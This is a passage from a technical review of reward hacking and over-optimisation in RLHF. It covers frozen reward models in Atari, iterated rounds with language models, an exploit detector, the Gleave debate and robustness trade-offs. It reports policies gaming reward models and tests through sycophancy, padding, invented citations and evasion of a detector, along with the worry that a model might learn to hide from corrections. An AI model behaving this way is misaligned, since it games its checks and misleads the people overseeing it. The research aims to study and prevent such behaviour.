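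Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested more directly what happens when feedback stops. They trained agents on nine Atari games with expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons, most of which a program generated from the game's score. They then froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent from scratch using it.

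Ibarz and colleagues found that new agents trained on a finished reward model did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with online feedback, although a finished model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse, and their game score collapsed while the predicted reward rose. With online feedback, the game score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, but persistent reward hacking appeared only when the feedback was frozen.

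The frozen reward model had been good enough for the agent that trained alongside it, but the second agent explored differently and found errors that the first had never reached. A successful online run therefore doesn't produce a reward model robust enough to reuse safely.

Neither team found a reliably better way to choose clips than picking them at random. Christiano and colleagues labelled the pairs on which an ensemble of three reward models disagreed most, but this made performance worse on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found that this method brought no improvement and slowed the reward model's updates, so they went back to random selection.

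### Four rounds with a language model

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) extended the gold-reward experiment to four rounds. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and most of the proxies had 70 million. In each round, the gold model labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 PPO steps with almost no KL penalty. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

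| Decision | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | newest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything | keeping everything worked best |
| Reward model | newest, mean or minimum of all rounds' models, or one model with averaged weights | little difference with small reward models |
| Starting policy | original, previous round's, or a blend of weights | the original was most reliable |

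In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive beyond that distance with any of the three ways of combining comparisons, as long as the policy restarted from the original each time. The gains shrank after the third round, and every configuration still over-optimised a little.

Fresh comparisons helped even when the dataset stayed the same size. When trained on only the newest data, the fourth reward model withstood much more optimisation than the first. Keeping all the data brought a further gain, mainly between 50 and 200 nats. Some of that gain may come from the larger dataset, since Wolf and colleagues report no reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons from the original policy. The old comparisons may also have helped because each restarted policy passes through the region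 they cover. Reusing them requires no extra labels but does require more computation, because the reward models train on a total of 10,000 comparisons over four rounds instead of 4,000.

The first round was also a weak baseline, because Wolf and colleagues started with 1,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely outperformed chance. A developer who begins with a large dataset may gain less from additional rounds.

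Combining reward models from different rounds became more useful at 160 million parameters, where taking the mean or the minimum of their scores gave results close to those from keeping all the data.

Results depended heavily on the weights from which the policy started each round. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses after long optimisation, which left few differences for training to reinforce. Starting from a blend of the latest policy's weights and its own starting weights led to steady improvement, but the most over-optimised runs did not recover. Correcting the reward model does not by itself repair a policy that has trained on the faulty one. Restarting the policy from its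 initial weights avoids this problem, but it repeats earlier training and may limit how far the policy can improve.

### Updating a detector instead

The loop's main expense is new human labels. Beigi and colleagues avoid collecting them by freezing the reward model and training the detector described earlier to recognise exploits as an adversarial policy discovers them.

Let A be the detector's estimate of the probability that a response is genuine. The adversarial policy earns

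r(x, y) + λ · ln A(x, y),

minus a KL penalty, so it looks for responses that the reward model scores highly and the detector accepts. The detector in turn trains on the adversarial policy's responses as examples of exploits and on human-preferred responses as examples of good ones.

Some high-scoring responses from the adversarial policy are simply good, so Beigi and colleagues filter them with the score

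(1 − C) · G.

G is the amount by which a new response outscores the human-preferred one, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C compares the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one with the direction from the rejected response to the new one, both in the reward model's hidden states. It equals 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.

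Suppose the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the new one 5, so G = 3. If C = 0.9, the filter gives 0.3, and the new response is probably like a better version of the preferred one. If C = 0.2, it gives 2.4, which suggests that the high score came from something else. The final policy's sycophancy rate was 36.4% with the filter and 40.3% without it. The detector also keeps training on stored exploits it had missed, much as the loop does better when it keeps old comparisons.

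In the second stage, Beigi and colleagues freeze the detector and train an ordinary policy on the reward

r(x, y) · A(x, y)^γ,

with γ set to 2 or 3. They checked the detector on 500 good responses and 500 exploits, all with high rewards. The reward model's average scores were almost equal, at 0.91 and 0.89, while the detector's averages were 0.89 and 0.21. Squaring the detector's averages gives 0.79 and 0.04, so a typical good response keeps most of its reward and a typical exploit loses nearly all of it. The formula needs positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.

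Policies trained with the detector were about as useful as those trained with plain PPO. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, helpfulness on the sycophancy task was 78.6 with the detector, 79.2 with plain PPO and 70.1 with a KL penalty. On the programming task, the policy's first attempt passed the held-out tests 38.4% of the time with the detector and 37.1% with plain PPO.

Transfer was uneven. In a separate test, a detector trained only on sycophancy cut the length of summaries from 347 tokens to 178, but reduced how often the model gamed programming tests only from 61.3% to 48.2%. A developer would probably need examples of gaming to suppress it well.

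Beigi and colleagues argue that a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, whereas the detector acts throughout training. But the detector is also frozen while the final policy trains, so the policy could in principle learn to fool both the reward model and the detector. They expect the detector to keep working because it has already faced an opponent that tried to evade it. Their comparison uses a reward model retrained only once, so it does not show whether a detector would work better than several rounds of fresh human labels. They acknowledge that the method may miss failures that come from the preference data itself.

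### Does the reward model need to be robust?

Two articles started a dispute about whether developers who keep collecting feedback need robust reward models. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that most alignment proposals use helper systems to train or check a main system, and argues that these proposals fail if the main system exploits its helpers. It rates the risk as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model and as low to medium for imitation learning, which gives the main system little incentive to exploit its helpers. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) raised the same concern in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* after finding a simple strategy that consistently beats superhuman Go programs.

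A critic replied in the online discussion that poor robustness only makes learning less efficient. Any reward model fails under enough optimisation, but nobody has to optimise against one that hard. Each batch of human feedback allows a little more optimisation, and the next batch corrects the reward model on the inputs the policy now produces. Errors on other inputs don't matter, because the developer keeps the policy and can discard the reward model. The critic expected larger models to need fewer labels, and thought that a policy that exploited its reward model between batches would mostly be less useful rather than dangerous.

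Gleave accepted much of this argument and agreed that the loop would probably work with enough human data, but objected that it might need far too much. Suppose a policy can mislead a reward model with any combination of twenty features. Twenty corrections might be enough if the reward model generalises well from each one, but it would need about a million if every combination requires its own correction. Explicit adversarial training has left models vulnerable, and Gleave saw no reason why the loop, which amounts to adversarial training without a dedicated search, should do better.

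The number of labels would matter most for skills beyond human level. Gleave argues that current fine-tuning largely brings out abilities a model already has, and that teaching it a new one takes many more training steps. If annotators cannot keep up, the policy trains for long stretches against an outdated reward model, which then has to be robust between rounds of feedback. The critic doubted that skills beyond human level would have to be new to the model, because predicting human text well may already require more than human ability. Fine-tuning could then still draw on what the model has learned.

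They also disagreed about whether brief exploitation leaves lasting damage. Gleave worried that rewarding bad behaviour could strengthen a part of the model that works against its developers, and that later corrections might only teach that part to hide. The critic thought occasional periods of exploitation would hardly change how the policy generalises. One proposed safeguard was to roll the policy back after each round of feedback and retrain it from the last checkpoint with the corrected reward model, so that the final policy would never have been rewarded for the exploits that people caught.

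In the later experiment by Wolf and colleagues, restarting from the original policy, an extreme version of the rollback, gave the best results, while policies that carried on after over-optimisation did not recover. This supports Gleave's worry that damage can last, though the damage was a loss of variety and not hidden hostility. The critic can point to the newest-data result, in which 1,000 fresh comparisons per round were enough to prevent a collapse, and to the absence of persistent hacking in Atari with online feedback. The main disagreement is about how the number of labels needed grows with the difficulty of the task, which none of these experiments measured.

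### Cost, hidden errors and delay

In Christiano's Atari experiments, clips took a few seconds to judge, so 5,000 comparisons took about five hours. That labor would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, against $25 for computing. Even so, *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) objected that the method needs thousands of labels and constant human supervision. If comparing two long reports takes five minutes, 5,000 comparisons take more than 400 hours, and policy training must either pause or continue against the old reward model.

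AI judges are faster, but they can share the policy's blind spots. Wang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often stabilise these blind spots instead of removing them.

Human judges cause a similar problem when they make consistent mistakes. In Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, Ibarz and colleagues got clearly worse results from human labels than from labels based on the game score. Annotators had tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to head in a promising direction, which trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. The researchers could detect this mistake by comparing the results with those from the game score. Essays have no such score, and if annotators prefer a persuasive but false answer, every new round of labels trains the reward model to score such answers highly. The critic in the 2023 dispute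 accepted this limit, and argued that online RLHF needs people who are hard to fool more than it needs a robust reward model. Gleave added that the loop stops working once responses are too complex for people to judge.

New labels also arrive only after the policy has produced the bad responses. During training, this may waste only computing time. After release, a chatbot can give many users bad advice before the next round of feedback, and an agent with access to a company's files can delete some. A habit can also persist after the reward that caused it is removed, as references to goblins did in OpenAI's models.

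## Robustness against average performance

Robust methods need new labels and extra computation and, less obviously, may make the policy worse in ordinary use. Studies disagree about how often this happens, partly because "performance" can mean any of four quantities.

### Four quantities called performance

Clean accuracy is the share of unmanipulated comparisons that a reward model ranks correctly. Gold reward at a fixed distance is the quality of a policy that has moved a given number of nats from the reference policy. Peak gold reward is the best quality a policy reaches during training. Worst-case reward is the lowest reward a policy could earn over an uncertainty set, so it depends on both the set and the policy.

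A method can reduce a reward model's accuracy on clean data and still raise the peak gold reward reached by optimizing against it. In Gao's formula for best-of-n, the gain in gold reward is d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose an ordinary reward model has α = 1 and β = 0.2, while a robust one ranks ordinary responses slightly less accurately and has α = 0.95 and β = 0.15. At a KL divergence of 0.25 nats, the ordinary model gives a slightly larger gain (0.45 against 0.44). The gains are equal at 1 nat, or about best-of-6, and beyond that the robust model gives the larger gain. Its gain peaks at 1.50, compared with 1.25 for the ordinary model.

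Clean accuracy weights an error by how often it occurs in the test pairs. If a reward model overrates one response in 10,000, removing the error raises clean accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points. But the same error can dominate training once a policy learns to produce that response. A developer who gave up half a percentage point of clean accuracy to remove the error would score lower on a benchmark but could get a much better policy.

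Tamber and colleagues saw a small effect of this kind. Their most strongly trained 8-billion-parameter reward model had a slightly higher loss on ordinary held-out pairs than the standard model (0.158 versus 0.157), but the policies trained against it won more comparisons.

### An argument from image classification

Research on images gave a reason to expect a trade-off. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built a simple task in which a classifier must predict a label of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of d weak features has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted slightly towards the label, by 3/√d.

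With 10,000 weak features, each leans toward the label by only 0.03 on average, so any one of them is nearly useless alone. But their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An adversary who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes its sign wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 is too small to flip its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

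Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with a clean error rate of δ has an accuracy of at most 19δ under attack, so one with 99% clean accuracy gets at most 19% under attack. The attack makes the weak features of a positive example look like those of a negative one. A classifier that still answers "positive" must also misclassify genuine negative examples that look identical. The attacked positives are at most 19 times as common as these negatives (0.95/0.05), which gives the bound.

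More data cannot remove this conflict. Tsipras and colleagues found, though, that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when there was very little training data, most clearly on handwritten digits. The altered images acted as extra training data. As the training set grew, the gain shrank and then became a loss.

### Does the argument apply to length?

Length seems to be one of the weak features, because longer answers tend to be better and a policy can easily write more. But the argument also depends on several premises that are only partly true of reward models.

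The trade-off between robustness and average performance assumes that nothing else contains the information that the robust model gives up. Response length, for example, is mostly a hint about content, and a capable reward model can judge the content directly. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, offers some evidence. A policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward by writing longer answers, but response lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. The accuracy lost by ignoring length should therefore shrink as reward models improve.

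The argument also assumes that the attack leaves the right label unchanged and makes the example indistinguishable from one with the opposite label. Padding does neither, because three hundred words of filler make an answer worse and a careful reader can tell a padded answer from a long, informative one. Padded answers with correct labels do not contradict the ordinary data, so a model can in principle fit both.

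Finally, the adversary in the image task attacks every example at full strength, whereas how hard a policy pushes on the reward model depends on how much it has been optimised. Best-of-4 sampling can make a response at most four times as likely, so length remains useful evidence of which answer is better. After a long reinforcement learning run, nearly all answers may be long, and length is then much less useful for telling them apart.

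The exception for small datasets may matter too. Reward models often learn from tens of thousands of comparisons, which is few for a task as broad as judging text, and adversarial examples may help simply as additional data. Tamber's experiments showed no drop in accuracy, which fits this explanation but is partly due to their design. The researchers kept only training strengths whose loss on ordinary pairs was below that of the standard 3-billion-parameter model, so the comparison excluded any strength that did clearly worse on those pairs.

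The argument still mostly holds for features that are proxies for something the reward model cannot check. For example, a precise citation is evidence that an answer is accurate. If the reward model cannot look citations up, ignoring them makes its scores less accurate, but rewarding them encourages the policy to invent some.

### The price of avoiding a doubtful response

Pessimistic methods can also lose quality by rejecting good responses that look risky. Suppose a risky-looking response is worth 1.5 if it is sound and −3 if it is an exploit, while a safe response is always worth 0.9. If a fraction q of the risky-looking responses are exploits, they are worth 1.5 − 4.5q on average. Replacing them with safe responses therefore raises average quality only when q exceeds 0.6/4.5, or about 13%.

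The pessimistic rules that Hahami and colleagues derived switch to the safe response much sooner. The table is based on the assumption that an ensemble's scores exactly match the true odds.

| Rule | Prefers the safe response when the share of exploits exceeds |
|---|---|
| Mean | 13.3% |
| Gaussian formula, β = 1 | 4.2% |
| Exact formula, β = 1 | 0.9% |
| Gaussian formula, β = 0.1 | 0.6% |
| Minimum | 0% |

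If 3% of doubtful responses are exploits, a doubtful response is worth 1.37 on average, and a rule that rejects doubtful responses loses 0.47 per rejection. If 30% are exploits, the average falls to 0.15, and the same rule gains 0.75 per rejection.

The share of doubtful responses that are exploits also changes during training. Suppose 2% of the reference policy's responses are doubtful but sound and 0.1% are exploits, so exploits make up about 5% of its doubtful responses. If training makes the sound ones twice as common and the exploits ten times as common, that share rises to 20%. Avoiding doubtful responses would lower average quality at the start of training and raise it later, which favours a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy.

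### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

A worst-case objective can also be too cautious because it penalizes a policy for a low reward even when no other policy would have done better. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) replaces the worst-case reward with the worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between a policy's reward and the best possible policy's reward under the same reward function.

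Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with proxy rewards of 1 and 0.6, and an adversary may change the rewards by a total of 1. An adversary that minimises the policy's reward subtracts 1 from the reward of whichever response the policy favours. The policy with the highest worst-case reward then returns each response half the time, ignoring the proxy's ranking. An adversary that maximises regret instead adds 1 to the reward of one of the responses. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret returns the first response 70% of the time, and its regret is 0.42 whichever reward the adversary raises.

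During training, Wang and colleagues add a bonus for responses that have high proxy scores but that the policy rarely produces. They also let the adversary's budget grow with the KL divergence from the reference policy. They compare the method with PPO and with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt.

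Peak gold reward was 0.79 with the standard worst-case objective, 1.20 with PPO, 1.27 with GRPO and 1.43 with the regret version. Guarding against the worst reward therefore gave a peak about a third lower than PPO's, while guarding against the worst regret gave a higher peak than both PPO and GRPO. But the regret version does not protect against a confidently wrong ranking. In the exact solution for a single prompt, the response with the highest proxy score always keeps the largest share of the probability, even if it is an exploit.

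### Does benchmark accuracy predict the policy?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its clean accuracy on a benchmark. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works by using 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven sets of tasks. The models' average results across these sets had a correlation of 0.87 with their benchmark scores.

Accuracy was much less informative for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models. Very low benchmark scores predicted poor policies, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Policy quality dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different starting model than the policy or was trained on different prompts, even if its score was high. Malik and colleagues compared the best checkpoint from each run, so their experiment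 cannot show which reward models delay over-optimisation.

*R-Align* (2026) shows that two reward models with similar accuracy on three benchmarks can produce very different policies. The reward models were language models used as judges, one with 14 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. Reward rose steadily in both training runs, but only the policy trained with the smaller judge kept improving. The other policy's results on general knowledge, science, code and instruction following collapsed.

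Better benchmarks may narrow this gap. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate significantly more strongly with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do.

### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still train a policy at very different speeds. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, attribute the difference to reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt.

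In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number for each response. A training step changes that number in proportion to

π(y) · (r(y) − average reward).

If all the likely responses score close to the average, every change to the policy is small. Razin and colleagues prove that the changes then stay small for a long time. The time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to (reward variance)^(−1/3), so a variance 1,000 times smaller raises this minimum time tenfold.

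They tested the idea with ArmoRM as the gold reward and a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. A sixth reward model kept the gold reward's ranking, but its scores were much closer together. The table shows some of these models, with all scores on the same scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on existing responses |
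|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, similar scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model that gave responses similar scores raised gold reward significantly more slowly than the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, even training on the gold reward raised it more slowly than training on a proxy. After one pass, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses.

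Those correlations come from six reward models. Among the five trained proxies, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rise together, so only the artificial sixth model separates them. The experiment shows that a reward model can lose the benefit of accuracy by giving responses similar scores, but it is weak evidence that variance matters more than accuracy among the reward models developers would train. In a second test with public reward models, the model with the highest variance raised proxy reward the most, but it was inaccurate and did not produce the best policies.

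Benchmark accuracy can also be misleading. Of the three proxies in the table, the most accurate on existing responses was the least accurate on the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

The ranking of reward models also depends on when training stops. With longer training, policies trained on proxy reward models levelled off in gold reward sooner than policies trained on the gold reward itself, and their gold reward could fall. Policies trained on accurate reward models typically reached a given gold reward at a smaller KL divergence. A reward model that ranks outputs accurately but gives them similar scores can therefore look poor after a fixed number of steps and good at a fixed KL divergence. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of outputs, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always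 optimal there. This may help explain why benchmark accuracy predicted Malik's best-of-n results so much better than the PPO results.

### Do robustness penalties slow learning?

Some robustness methods make scores more alike, so they might have the same drawback. Shrinking all scores by the same factor is harmless if the developer lowers the KL coefficient to match, and GRPO cancels the shrinkage by dividing by the spread of scores for each prompt. The risk comes from penalties that specifically remove differences between likely responses. A paraphrase term could do this if some rewordings are better than others, and clipping removes the differences among all responses whose scores are beyond the limit.

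Hong's sum-to-zero penalty should not bring scores closer together, because it shifts all scores in a batch by the same amount. Pessimism can bring them closer together when the best responses are also the most uncertain, but it can also push them apart when it lowers the score of an exploit. Razin and colleagues suggest that combining several reward models may reduce the risk of low variance.

Distance penalties differ in how much they slow early training. A KL penalty has zero slope at the reference policy, so it has little effect at first. The penalty in Laidlaw's ORPO grows in proportion to √χ² from the start. Since the proxy reward can rise by at most σ√χ², a penalty with coefficient σ√(1 − r²) cancels at least 44% of the initial gain in proxy reward at r = 0.9 and 95% at r = 0.3.

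Recent studies support the link between reward variance and learning, but they don't test robustness penalties. *Learning from Failures* (2026) found that small, controlled policies gained more reward when reward variance was higher. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) applies Razin's result to reasoning tasks, where most prompts are too easy or too hard to produce any variance, and concentrates training on the prompts that do. A direct test would train policies on reward models with and without a robustness penalty, matched for accuracy on the policy's responses, and plot gold reward against both training steps and KL divergence. No published study seems to have done this.

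### Measured costs

The table compares each method with the baseline from its own study. "Unchanged" means the method leaves the reward model as it is, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Trained or selected policy | Shift, attack or worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted comparisons, Mandal and colleagues (2B, ρ = 0.2) | −0.1 points | – | +0.6 points on RewardBench |
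| Sum-to-zero penalty, Hong and colleagues (3B) | +0.1 points | gold reward rose for longer | +1.1 points on unfamiliar pairs |
| Paraphrase term, Wu and colleagues | −1.7 to −5.7 points | preferred in up to 59% of comparisons | −2.2 to +4.3 points |
| Pessimistic ensemble, Coste and colleagues | – | about 30% more gold reward in best-of-n | – |
| KL penalty, Gao and colleagues | unchanged | no gain at a fixed distance | – |
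| Max-min over correlated rewards, Liu and colleagues | unchanged | below ORPO in three of five environments | above ORPO in all five |
| Worst-case regret, Wang and colleagues | unchanged | peak of 1.43, against 1.27 for GRPO | – |
| Adv-RM, Bukharin and colleagues | +0.7 points | slightly higher peak | its own attack stopped working |
| Combined adversarial training, Tamber and colleagues (8B) | +0.9 points | won 46.3%, lost 42.6% | – |
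| REFORM, Pathmanathan and Huang | −0.6 and −1.8 points | as fluent, slightly less harmful | smaller losses on edited text |
| Detector, Beigi and colleagues | unchanged | helpfulness of 78.6, against 79.2 | test gaming of 18.4%, against 56.9% |

Clean accuracy clearly drops only with the paraphrase term. REFORM's losses are small, and the other changes are at most one point. In theory, the losses need not be this small. In the chat-and-code example, the safer reward model makes 2.5 percentage points more errors if the mixture never changes.

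The larger losses in average performance appear in the policies, mostly when the uncertainty set is too broad. The standard worst-case objective had the lowest peak in Wang's comparison, and most values of r in Liu's sweep produced a policy worse than the reference policy.

Whether Liu's max-min method sacrifices average performance depends on what one averages over. In the traffic simulation, it earned less true reward than ORPO. Liu and colleagues also drew 1,000 possible reward functions at each of several correlations with the proxy and averaged each policy's results over them. In both the traffic and pandemic simulations, max-min policies had the highest average and the lowest variance across a wide range of correlations. A developer who is unsure which of these functions is right would therefore often prefer max-min, although ORPO would be preferable for traffic if the developer were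 confident about the true reward.

Gold-reward experiments such as Gao's can plot gold reward at a fixed distance from the reference policy, but studies that use an AI judge to compare finished policies usually don't. A robust policy that wins such a comparison may have learned from better scores, or it may simply have moved less far from the reference. Tamber's policies won more often and stayed closer to the reference, so their win rates alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.
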